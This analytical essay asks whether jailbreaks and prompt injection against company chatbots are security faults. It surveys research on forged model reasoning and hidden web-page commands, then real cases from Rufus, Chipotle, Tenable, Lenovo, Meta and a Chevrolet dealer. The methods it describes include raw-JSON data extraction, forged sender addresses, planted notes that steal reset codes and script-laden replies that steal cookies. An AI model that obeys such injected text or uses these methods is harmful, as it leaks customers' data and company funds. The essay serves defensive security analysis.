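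They then tested whether the confusion leads to successful attacks. For each of 313 harmful requests, a second model forged a passage of the target's private reasoning. The researchers sent the request and the passage together in one user message and tried each request only once. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4 percent of the requests under ordinary attacks. With the forged reasoning, attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three of the models and 17 to 52 percent of the time against the three versions of GPT-5.

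Style mattered far more than the quality of the argument. An absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 percent of the time, against 63 percent for a plausible one. But a rewording meant to keep the argument and remove only the typical marks of reasoning cut average success from 61 to 10 percent. Before the rewording, the forged text had a reasoning score of 79 percent, higher than the 68 percent average for the model's genuine reasoning. Afterwards it scored 29 percent. When Ye and colleagues sorted the attempts by this score, the lowest group succeeded 9 percent of the time and the highest 90 percent.

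The same technique worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, except on the smallest model, where it reached 26 percent. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded between 56 and 70 percent of the time on every model. The forgery that bypassed the developer's safety rules in the chat test also made agents act against the user's wishes.

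A further test on agents kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates included a statement that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the command scored lowest as user text to 70 percent where it scored highest. The airline customer who claims to be a supervisor does something similar, but in a chat message instead of a web page.

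These results suggest that both attacks exploit a model's failure to recognise where text comes from, rather than a failure to rank sources. Forging a model's reasoning helps an attacker only if the model gives more weight to its own reasoning than to a user's message.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) also argues that models do learn the ranking. Developers train them to follow it, and ordinary training conversations reinforce it, because the assistant in them almost always obeys instructions after a system prompt. The model then gives more influence to text that carries a privileged marker. This is compatible with the finding that style can outweigh the marker, because a model can respond to both. Operators therefore have reason to label text carefully. If the airline's software copied a passenger's file into the developer message, the file would gain the airline's authority without any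 forgery.

The distinction affects what training can achieve. Ye and colleagues think current models resist known attacks mostly by memorising what they look like. Such a defence has to anticipate each new wording, and it can also make the model treat legitimate text as an attack. A model trained to reject anything resembling private reasoning would also have to reject its own reasoning, and an airline agent trained to treat refund demands as attacks might turn away passengers who are owed a refund.

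Ye and colleagues measured activations in only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and did not examine the largest commercial ones. Rewriting a passage may also change more than its style, but a weaker argument is unlikely to explain why the rewritten forgeries performed poorly, since the absurd ones worked so well. The researchers studied only jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted source, and they note that there are other kinds.

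### Ciphers, lies and vague rules

A harmful request in Morse code does not pretend to come from someone else, so if it succeeds, that is hard to describe as one message outranking another. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often do not conflict with any earlier instruction in the conversation. Safety training nominally counts as a higher-ranked instruction, but the top-ranked instructions need not appear in the text the model reads, so there may be no second instruction to compare with the request.

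The agent may correctly rank the airline's policy above the customer's wishes and still pay the passenger who falsely claims to have bought insurance, because the ranking does not determine which claims to believe. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when they interpret a user's request, which is reasonable for most passengers but also helps the dishonest one.

Whether the passenger's lie exploits a failure to rank instructions depends largely on how the airline writes its rule. If the policy requires the agent to confirm the insurance in the booking record, an agent that accepts the passenger's word has put the customer's text above a higher-tier instruction from the operator.

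Vague rules cause problems even when everyone is honest. Suppose the airline tells its agent to be flexible with customers who have had a bad experience, and a passenger asks for a refund after missing a wedding. Ranking the instructions doesn't settle whether "flexible" covers this request, so it can't show whether the request conflicts with the rule. Developers have tried to handle such cases by having the model consider the operator's purpose. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to treat an unrelated question, such as one about fluid dynamics put to a car dealer's bot, as a conflict even if no rule mentioned it. OpenAI similarly wants a recipe app's assistant to decline a request for sports news. But an operator may not mind an occasional unrelated question, and the model has only a few sentences from which to guess what the operator would want.

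OpenAI also tells models not to let a user's commands, moral appeals or clever arguments change how they interpret a higher rule. This works well for a flat prohibition. But to apply a rule about bad experiences, the agent has to consider the customer's story, which is also the customer's means of persuasion. The 2026 revision may not help much. Mowshowitz welcomes its longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what to do in difficult cases.

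The ranking view therefore works best when the rule is clear and the attacker pretends to have authority, as in the case of the fake supervisor. It doesn't explain the false insurance claim or the missed wedding well.

### Trained refusals and written rules

The two rules differ in how they reach the model as well as in rank. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many examples and adjusting its weights until it usually refuses. That tendency is then present in every conversation, even if nobody mentions it. The airline's refund rule may first reach the model in the system prompt. The model has probably never been trained on attempts to break that particular rule, so it has to rely on a general tendency to follow system prompts.

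The rule's position in the prompt may also matter. When Ye and colleagues applied their classifier to system prompts, the later a passage came, the lower it scored as system text, and inserting extra system markers made no difference. They suggest this explains an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. If an airline adds its refund rule to the end of a long policy, the rule may therefore carry less weight than the airline expects.

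Wallace and colleagues provide some evidence that training a model to rank instructions works better than writing the ranking in its system message. They took a copy of the model that had not been trained on the ranking and gave it a system message that set out the order of priority and told it to ignore attempts to override higher instructions. A copy trained on examples resisted attacks far better, and combining the two methods sometimes worked best. But the experiment did not compare a trained refusal with a written business rule.

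A looser comparison supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues found that the OpenAI models they attacked refused almost all harmful requests until the researchers added the forged reasoning. But the airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested broke its written policy in most of its booking changes without any attack. The two studies used different models, though, and an airline's policy has many more conditions to get wrong than a ban on helping people build bombs.

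Evidence also suggests that trained refusals have no simple advantage over written rules. The forged reasoning defeated them most of the time on several models, so a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a carefully written one. A written rule can also benefit from training that never mentioned it. The model that Wallace and colleagues trained became better at protecting passwords in its system prompt, although its training examples included no attacks aimed at passwords. If that result carries over, a chatbot would follow an airline's refund rule more reliably whenever the developer improved the model's general adherence to system prompts.

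A researcher could compare the two approaches directly by training a refund rule into one copy of a model, writing the same rule in the system prompt of another, and running the same attacks on both. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues did this. Even if the trained copy resisted more attacks, an airline whose fares change often might prefer the written rule because it can be edited without retraining.

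## The case that a jailbroken company chatbot is a security problem

A customer who persuades the airline's agent to ignore its refund rule gets money only if the agent has a tool that pays refunds. If the airline's programmers had connected only the look-up tool, even the most persuasive customer could get only a promise of a refund or a false statement that the airline had paid one.

People who want companies to treat bypasses as security faults therefore start with what the application can already access and do. A bypass can expose four things: the underlying model's general abilities, the material the model can read, the tools it can call, and its power to speak for the company. The table sorts the main public cases by these four. The press called several of them jailbreaks, but none clearly required defeating a model's safety training.

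| Case | What it opened | What people got | Known cost to the company | Test or real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Rufus, 2026 | General abilities | Code, a recipe, technical answers | Computing, amount unknown | Real use, which journalists repeated |
| Chipotle's Pepper, 2026 | General abilities | A free coding assistant | Computing and a repair, amount unknown | Real use |
| A client of Quarkslab, 2026 | Readable material | Staff procedures, details of the system | None reported | Researchers' test |
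| Tenable's travel agent, 2025 | Tools | Invented card details, a free trip | None | Researchers' test on their own agent |
| Companies with bug bounties, 2026 | Tools | Customer data, emails from a support address | More than $50,000 in bounties | Researcher's tests |
| Lenovo's Lena, 2025 | Tools, through a web browser | Login cookies | A repair | Researchers' test |
| Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Tools | Control of Instagram accounts | A breach affecting up to 20,225 people, by Meta's count | Real abuse |
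| A Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | Speech | An offer of a car for $1 | Chat taken offline | Real use, as a prank |
| DPD, 2024 | Speech | Swearing and a rude poem | Embarrassment and a repair | Real use |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Speech | Wrong advice about a discount | C$812.02 | No attack |

### The abilities of the underlying model

An operator can build a shop assistant by instructing a general model to do only that job. The model can still write programs and solve equations, so a customer who gets past the instructions can use those abilities at the operator's expense.

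On 6 March 2026, an X user posted a conversation in which Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app and website, answered a question about converting sensor readings into digital data for a robot. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes Rufus's formula as correct. When the site's reporter tested Rufus, it compared two families of processor on the first try, though a reader objected that this is a fair question to ask a shop. Rufus also began to answer a question about whether the AI bubble would burst but broke off, and the reporter's other attempts failed.

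The trade publication CIO.com also reproduced the misuse in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). Examples circulating by then included a short program for the Fibonacci sequence and a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Getting a recipe doesn't require defeating safety training, because any general chatbot would give one. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported on 24 March that Amazon had still not tightened the limits.

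The Chipotle case is harder to establish. In March, Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket, posted a conversation on LinkedIn in which the restaurant chain's chatbot, Pepper, answered a coding question. CX Foundation, which reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem, also lists Docket among the companies that sell tests for such agents, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the story.

Chipotle denied there had been anything to fix. Its spokesperson, Sally Evans, told CIO.com in April that "the viral post was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. Evans did not answer further questions about what Pepper used instead or why the company thought the image was fake.

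Then a developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how Chipotle's software exchanged messages with Pepper and wrote a program to do the same without the chat window. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, this inspired Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist" in Brooklyn, to connect Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source program for writing software with AI. Dezendorf called the result ChipotlAI Max. According to the project's page, as quoted on 5 June in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), Pepper ran on Amelia, a product of the software company IPsoft, and was "still live". Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its system to shut the project out.

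The original screenshot may still have been fake, since neither Hooda nor Chipotle has published evidence that would settle it. But the denial that Pepper could write code is hard to reconcile with a coding tool that ran on it and a repair that cut the tool off. Gizmodo interviewed Dezendorf but does not describe running the tool, and Chipotle could have changed Pepper after April. Pepper could most likely write code by the time Soltan and Dezendorf connected to it, whether or not the screenshot was real.

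ChipotlAI Max also shows why a company might fail to notice such use. *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI* (Lockhart, 2026) points out that a restaurant does not want to make customers open an account before they ask about a burrito, so its chatbot has to serve strangers. Controls on data do not help, because they act when someone requests a restricted file, and a person who wants free code has no need to request one. The company can limit how many messages each visitor sends, but a program can delete its cookies and change its network address to look like a new visitor each time.

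Estimates of the cost vary widely. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO.com that a question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a small programming task uses more than 2,000 and costs about ten times as much. If 5 percent of conversations cost ten times as much as the rest, they would make up about a third of the bill. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research similarly estimates that 5 to 8 percent of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the spending. Both estimates assume a share of misuse rather than measuring it.

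A third of the bill may also be a small sum. At $10 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs two cents. Nader Henein of the research company Gartner doubts that misuse will "break the bank", because most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replies that free versions soon limit complex requests, and that many company chatbots have no limit. A follow-up article, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggests that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers.

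That advice suits the occasional visitor who wants a recipe better than a program that can send requests all day. Someone who wants to harm the company could use such a program just to run up its bill, which security specialists call a "denial of wallet" attack.

The law may offer operators little help. HackerDNA warns testers that unauthorised prompt injection can be a computer crime. But the lawyers Gizmodo consulted thought a prosecution over ChipotlAI Max highly unlikely, because Pepper was open to the public. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared the project to taking too many free samples at a supermarket. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, thought Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use but would struggle to show damages. Lev-Aritz thought Dezendorf took a greater risk by publishing a guide to doing the same with other companies' chatbots, because the guide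 could help prove intent.

### The material the model can read

A support bot must have access to a company's procedures to answer questions about them. It may also have access to notes the company wrote for staff, which customers can try to get it to repeat.

In November 2026, the French security company Quarkslab described a test of a customer's support assistant, run on its pre-release version. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, reports that the testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 all asked the assistant to reveal something about itself, and none worked. In these attempts, the testers hid the question inside ordinary ones, forged the output of the agent's tools and tried known tricks for extracting a system prompt.

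The testers then stopped asking for information about the assistant and asked only that it reply in raw JSON, a structured notation that programs use to exchange data, instead of prose. The first such attempt failed, but the next one, the 131st overall, got something back. They eventually obtained the names of the agents that shared the work, the tools and the values passed to them, the verdicts of a safety classifier, and internal procedures for support staff. With a working method, they used a short script to collect the procedures one subject at a time.

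El Yadini reproduced the attack in a mock system for an invented health insurer. A member who asks about a claim in the normal way gets a sentence or two in reply. If the member asks the same question but requests raw JSON, the reply contains everything the look-up tool returned, including fields meant only for the software. The question is legitimate in both cases, so an instruction to refuse suspicious questions does not help. The server passes the model's output to the member's screen unchanged. El Yadini concludes that the company has to filter the answers.

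The assistant disclosed documents but never its system prompt. The operator probably had more reason to keep the documents private, since OWASP advises operators to assume that customers will discover the system prompt. Safety training played no visible part, because a staff manual is not the kind of harmful content that developers train models to recognise. El Yadini does not report that the testers obtained any customer's records. The mock system is simpler than the real one, and it uses a small OpenAI model because the testers never learned which model the customer used. It demonstrates the method but does not show how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

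Staff procedures could still be useful to a fraudster. If the airline's internal manual told staff to accept medical certificates for claims under $500 without calling the doctor, a customer who obtained it would know to keep a false claim below that amount.

On 22 December 2025, the British company Pen Test Partners published several flaws in the chatbot of the cross-Channel rail operator Eurostar, including guardrails that could be bypassed and a failure to verify conversation numbers. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, Eurostar accused Pen Test Partners' researchers of blackmail.

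### The tools the model can call

The risk is greater when a model can act. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) gives a simple demonstration. Tenable, a security company that sells protection for AI systems, built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees create agents without writing code. The agent could create, show and edit bookings in a shared list, and had written instructions restricting what it should do. Tenable filled the list with invented customers and card numbers, then attacked the agent.

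The agent at first refused to reveal its tools. When the researchers presented the same request as if it were part of the agent's instructions, it listed every action it could take. They then asked, without disguising the request, for the bookings with three consecutive numbers. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches one booking at a time, expecting this to limit customers to their own records, but the agent called the tool three times and returned the card details for each booking.

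Last, they asked the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The agent had permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates or add guests, but that permission also covered the price. Since Tenable designed both the agent and the attack, the test shows that a plausible mistake can have serious results, but not how many companies have made it.

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, tested real companies and presented the work in 2026 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the work earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, but does not break the sum down by technique.

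One company's chatbot let customers continue a conversation by email and sent them transcripts. It identified customers by the sender's address, which is easy to forge. De Ceukelaire emailed it from a victim's forged address and used a simple prompt to make it send the victim a phishing message from the company's support address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that most security teams would not treat phishing through chat transcripts as urgent on its own. Forging the address makes the problem more serious, because the chatbot then mistakes the attacker for the victim.

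Some agents could also read billing statements or change account details. An attacker posing as the victim could ask for the victim's data and receive a copy of the reply. Where the company's mail server checked for forgeries, De Ceukelaire could sometimes send a message with two sender addresses. The server checked one, and the agent looked up the account belonging to the other. In these attacks the agent does roughly what its operator wants it to do for a verified customer, but without any proof of the sender's identity. The attacks exploit faulty identification more than any failure of the model to follow its instructions, and safety training does not address them.

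Another technique more closely resembles the airline's refund. Some support software displays the quoted lines of an email as earlier messages in the conversation, so an attacker can write an email that quotes a fake reply from the support team approving a refund. In Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's example, the agent treats the quoted reply as real and pays $4,200. The company in the example is a placeholder, so the payment may be hypothetical.

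Ye and colleagues found that a model can mistake a user's words for text from a more trusted source because of their style. In the forged approval, the software labels the text as the company's before the model reads it, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would pay.

De Ceukelaire also used agents against the companies that ran them. Many support inboxes receive automatic emails from other services, such as password reset codes for the company's social media accounts. An attacker can plant an indirect injection by sending the agent a short, innocent-looking note on what to do with the next message from one of those services. The attacker then requests a real password reset. If the agent still has the note in memory when the code arrives, it passes the code to the attacker.

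Ayoub and De Ceukelaire argue that having an employee approve each action may not prevent such losses, because attackers can deceive the employee as well. A single email can contain a formatted version, which the employee's mail program displays, and a plain-text version, which the agent reads. The employee sees a routine request for a password reset and approves the agent's draft, which responds to the plain-text version.

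#### Lenovo's chatbot and the staff's browsers

Sometimes a model can cause an action without having a tool for it. In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews tested Lena, a customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They sent it a single 400-character message (*Lenovo "Lena" AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection*, 2025). The message began with a question about a laptop and asked for the answer in several formats, including HTML, the code of web pages. It also asked for a picture from an address that did not exist, with an instruction for the browser to follow when the picture failed to load.

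Lena wrote the code as requested. The website did not check it, so the browser that displayed the reply ran it and sent the user's session cookies to the researchers' server. A session cookie is a small piece of data that keeps a person logged in, and anyone who copies it may be able to use the account without a password. The reply stayed in the conversation history, so when the researchers asked for a human and an employee opened the conversation, the employee's browser ran the same code and sent the employee's cookies too.

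Cybernews warned that an attacker could use them to enter Lenovo's support system and read other customers' conversations, and perhaps go further into the company's network. The researchers did not try to run commands on Lenovo's computers. Lenovo confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo's "People-Pleasing" AI Chatbot* adds that it is unclear whether criminals had already exploited it.

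Of these cases, Lenovo's comes closest to involving safety training, because developers train models to refuse to write malicious code. CPO Magazine writes that Lena apparently had some guardrails and that the researchers overcame them by insisting. But it does not establish whether the guardrails were GPT-4's or Lenovo's, and the message presented the code as part of a product description.

The case also qualifies the rule that words cannot give a model a tool it lacks. Lena had no tool for reading cookies, but the employee's browser read them. To know what a chatbot can do, an operator has to consider every program that runs or acts on its output, as well as the tools its programmers deliberately connected.

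#### Meta's support assistant

All of these attacks on tools were tests. The largest known case of real abuse involved an assistant that Meta built to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. According to Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached*, the abuse began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, describes the method from a video that hackers released. The attacker first used a network connection that appeared to be near the victim's home. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code, which let the attacker set a new password. The method failed on accounts with a second login step, such as a code by text message.

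Attackers took over the accounts of the Obama White House and of the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force and posted pro-Iranian images on them. They also took short account names, which they valued at more than half a million dollars in total. Meta told the Maine attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people, but SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* notes that some of these may have been owners recovering their own accounts. Android Authority later relayed a New York Times report of about 34,000 affected users, with roughly 20,000 accounts compromised.

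The attackers did not have to jailbreak the assistant, and they did not obviously override its instructions. Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one conversation. Meta says the support tool worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant that it did not check whether the new email address belonged to the account.

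Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argued that fixing one fault would not be enough. He thought Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others and no way to block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots are not yet trustworthy enough for such work. If Meta's account is correct, the incident is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the missing check would have let the request through however well the model behaved. It is better evidence that criminals will exploit a support agent when they find that it has valuable powers.

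### The power to speak for the company

Even a chatbot with no tools or private documents writes to customers in the company's name. The best-known attempt to exploit this, in December 2023, targeted a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California.

The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* reports that a visitor named Colin Fraser posed as a manager and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a car from $18,633 to $17,300 and later added a weekend at a resort. Another visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to repeat a sentence declaring each offer legally binding. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed.

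The dealership added a new guardrail, but a visitor got past it by posing as the head of OpenAI, and the dealership took the chat offline for a time. According to CX Foundation, it did not honour the deal. Bakke's joke spread around the world and brought the dealership some unwelcome publicity. If the dealership had written any rules about prices, the visitors broke them by direct injection. Safety training was not involved.

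In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD, Ashley Beauchamp, could not get through to a human, so he asked the company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. The chatbot did both. DPD blamed a faulty update and corrected it. Not swearing is the kind of default that OpenAI lets users turn off, so this too is not a jailbreak in the strict sense.

Neither case reached a court. People who argue that companies must answer for what their chatbots write usually cite a different case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), which was decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The customer in that case, Jake Moffatt, did not attack the chatbot.

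Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that explained this.

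To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

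The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling shows that a company can be liable for wrong information from its chatbot, but not whether it would be liable after a jailbreak or prompt injection. The chatbot may not have used a language model, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT.

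Bakke would have had trouble meeting the same test. Someone who dictates a chatbot's answer can hardly claim to have relied on it reasonably, and few buyers would believe that a dealer meant to sell a new car for a dollar. A customer who made the false insurance claim to the airline would be in an even worse position, because the customer would have misled the company.

The outcome could be different if the attack misleads a third party. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe chatbots that treat every page on a company's website as reliable, including customer forum comments. An attacker posts a comment about a promotional code that does not exist, and the chatbot later offers the code to another customer, with a citation that makes it look official. A customer who buys something because of the offer has relied on the company's own chatbot, much as Moffatt did, and has not attacked anything. No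 court has ruled on such a case, but it is a more plausible way for an injection to lead to a payment than the one-dollar car.

### How a small bypass can lead to a larger one

CX Foundation considers a misbehaving chatbot a minor embarrassment unless it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. St-Maurice sees free code as a symptom of a larger problem. He suggests that an attacker who gets some will wonder what else the chatbot might do.

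A chatbot that writes programs for strangers is stronger evidence of a security problem when the operator's other rules are in the same system prompt as the instruction to stay on topic. If the refund rule is there, the operator has some reason to worry, though a model may follow a firm rule about money more reliably than a vague one about its subject. If a check in the refund tool protects the money, the off-topic programs reveal almost nothing about the risk to refunds.

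Small disclosures can also help an attacker plan. The list of tools that Tenable's agent revealed did no harm by itself, but the researchers learned from it which actions to request. Lenovo's chatbot only had to write a reply in a particular format for researchers to obtain an employee's login. Security testers commonly judge a flaw by the whole chain of attacks it makes possible, which is the best reason to take cases that seem trivial seriously.

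Intigriti, which sells security testing and runs bounty programmes, makes the stronger claim that getting past a model's safety limits may enable the model to call a tool. This would connect jailbreaks in the strict sense to the operator's losses, but none of the incidents here includes that step. People obtained account data, staff manuals or a free trip by breaking an operator's rule, pretending to be someone else, or making a request that nothing prevented.

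Some companies already treat such attacks as security faults. Researchers built an agent in Copilot Studio, extracted data from it by prompt injection and reported the problem to Microsoft. According to their account, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft rated the problem critical and issued a fix within two months. The researchers' tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for the malicious text they had used, so an attacker might still succeed with different wording.

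## The case that the fault lies in what the application lets the model do

If Microsoft's fix was mainly a filter, the agent kept the access that had made it worth attacking. Some security specialists would look first at that access. They argue that a refund rule in a system prompt is only a request to the model, and that a company relying on it has left a check out of its software. In their view, a customer who talks the agent into paying a refund exposes a fault that was already there.

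Some online shops once made a similar mistake. They sent an item's price to the customer's browser and accepted whatever price came back with the order, so a shopper could change it to a dollar. Programmers fixed this by looking up the price on the shop's own server, rather than trying to make shoppers honest or recognise suspicious prices. On this view, an airline that relies on a persuadable model to enforce its refund rule also gives customers a way to change the decision.

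### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that can be made to misuse its rights by someone who doesn't have those rights. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident on a shared computer. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. Users could not write to the folder, but they could tell the compiler where to save its output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

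The airline's agent is in the same position as the compiler if its refund tool accepts any booking. It takes instructions from a customer who can't issue refunds, but it can refund any ticket the airline has sold.

David C recommends that engineers treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of a kind of code injection. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the requester's rights before it uses its own. A language model can't reliably tell whose words it is acting on, so he calls it "inherently confusable". Engineers can make an attack less likely or less harmful, but some risk remains. If a company can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

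He suggests judging the possible damage by considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The airline can test its design this way by imagining a web page where any customer could enter a booking number, press a button and receive a refund. If it would never publish such a page, it shouldn't give its agent a tool that does the same thing.

His post also repeats a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The post applies this to emails from strangers, but it also works for a support chat. A passenger may look at a booking and ask for a refund but may not approve one. An agent that has read the passenger's message should therefore only be able to submit the request, and something other than the model has to decide whether to approve it.

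David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### OWASP's incident count

OWASP gives much the same advice in its 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP tells developers to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, adds that a system prompt should not be the only control on who may do what. This is milder than Respan's summary because it allows the prompt to be one control among several.

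Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that three years earlier prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. He now thinks prompt injection is unavoidable, because attackers improve their techniques faster than models learn to detect them.

The new edition is the first to check practitioners' opinions against recorded failures. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter.

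Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's top ten. According to Mend.io (2026), which sells tools for finding flaws in software, both the vote and the incident data supported this rise, but they differed on prompt injection, which would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP replies that strong defences keep the number of incidents low.

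That may be true, but the incident data can't confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if their successes did little damage, or if companies didn't disclose them. An injection that made an agent delete files might also have been recorded as excessive agency. To choose between these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attacks were attempted, or to compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones.

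The data are even less informative about refunds, because vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in software that many organisations use. An airline that loses $200 to a persuasive customer has no reason to report the loss to such a database, and may never notice it. Incident counts also do not measure cost. Mend.io infers from the many recorded cases of misinformation, which voters had ranked near the bottom, that the most expensive failures involved no attacker, but the number of cases suggests only that such failures are common.

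Failures that happen without an attacker strengthen the case for checks in code. A refund tool that checks the fare would stop an agent's own mistakes, such as those Yu and colleagues recorded, just as reliably as it would stop a refund that a customer had tricked the agent into making.

### Three designs for the refund rule

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of design can matter. Suppose that 1,000 customers a month try to get a refund they are not entitled to, and that the average ticket costs $200. If s is the share of them who succeed, then

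expected monthly loss = 1,000 × s × $200

In the simplest design, the rule exists only in the prompt. Assume that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of persuading the agent. If every customer tries once, 50 succeed and the airline loses $10,000. But a customer who fails can open a new chat. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

s = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

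With ten attempts each, about 40 percent of the customers succeed and the loss rises to roughly $80,000. Real attempts are not independent, because once somebody publishes a wording that works, other customers can copy it. The 5 percent success rate per attempt then no longer applies.

A safer refund tool reads the fare class from the booking record and returns an error for the cheapest fares. Even if customers persuade the agent to grant refunds, the airline pays nothing, however many people try, unless the tool has a bug. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a bug lets every attempt through for a month, the expected loss from 1,000 attempts at $200 each is 0.001 × 1,000 × $200, or $200. According to Meta, a bug of this sort led to the takeover of Instagram accounts.

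The check also makes attacks easier to detect. In the prompt-only design, a forbidden refund looks like any other payment, but when code rejects the refund, the rejection appears in the airline's logs. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers usually need several tries to refine a method.

The third design adds the exception for insured passengers who fall ill. Code can confirm the insurance but not the illness. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 customers have insurance and none of them was ill. The code rejects the other 700. If the agent believes 60 percent of the remaining claims, it pays 180 false ones and the airline loses $36,000. If the agent had also taken customers' word about the insurance, it would have paid 600 claims, worth $120,000.

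| Design | Who gets a forbidden refund | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt only, one attempt each | 5 percent of 1,000 customers | $10,000 |
| Rule in the prompt only, ten attempts each | About 40 percent of 1,000 | About $80,000 |
| Fare class checked in code | Nobody, unless the code has a bug | $0, or $200 with the assumed bug |
| Illness exception, insurance checked in code | 60 percent of the 300 with insurance | $36,000 |

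The argument for a coded check is weaker if the model is very reliable. If each attempt had a 0.1 percent chance of success and everyone tried once, the airline would lose $200 with the prompt-only design, the same as with the coded check and its assumed bug. With ten attempts each, it would lose about $2,000, which a large airline might accept to avoid the programming. But the airline cannot know the success rate of an attack nobody has invented yet, while a programmer can read and test the fare check.

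A more obedient model would not necessarily reduce the $36,000. The agent in that design follows its instructions and believes a lie.

### Rights, caps and approvals

Wilson's recommendations go beyond refunds. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, summarises them as read-only tools, requests made under the user's own identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin also notes that Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company.

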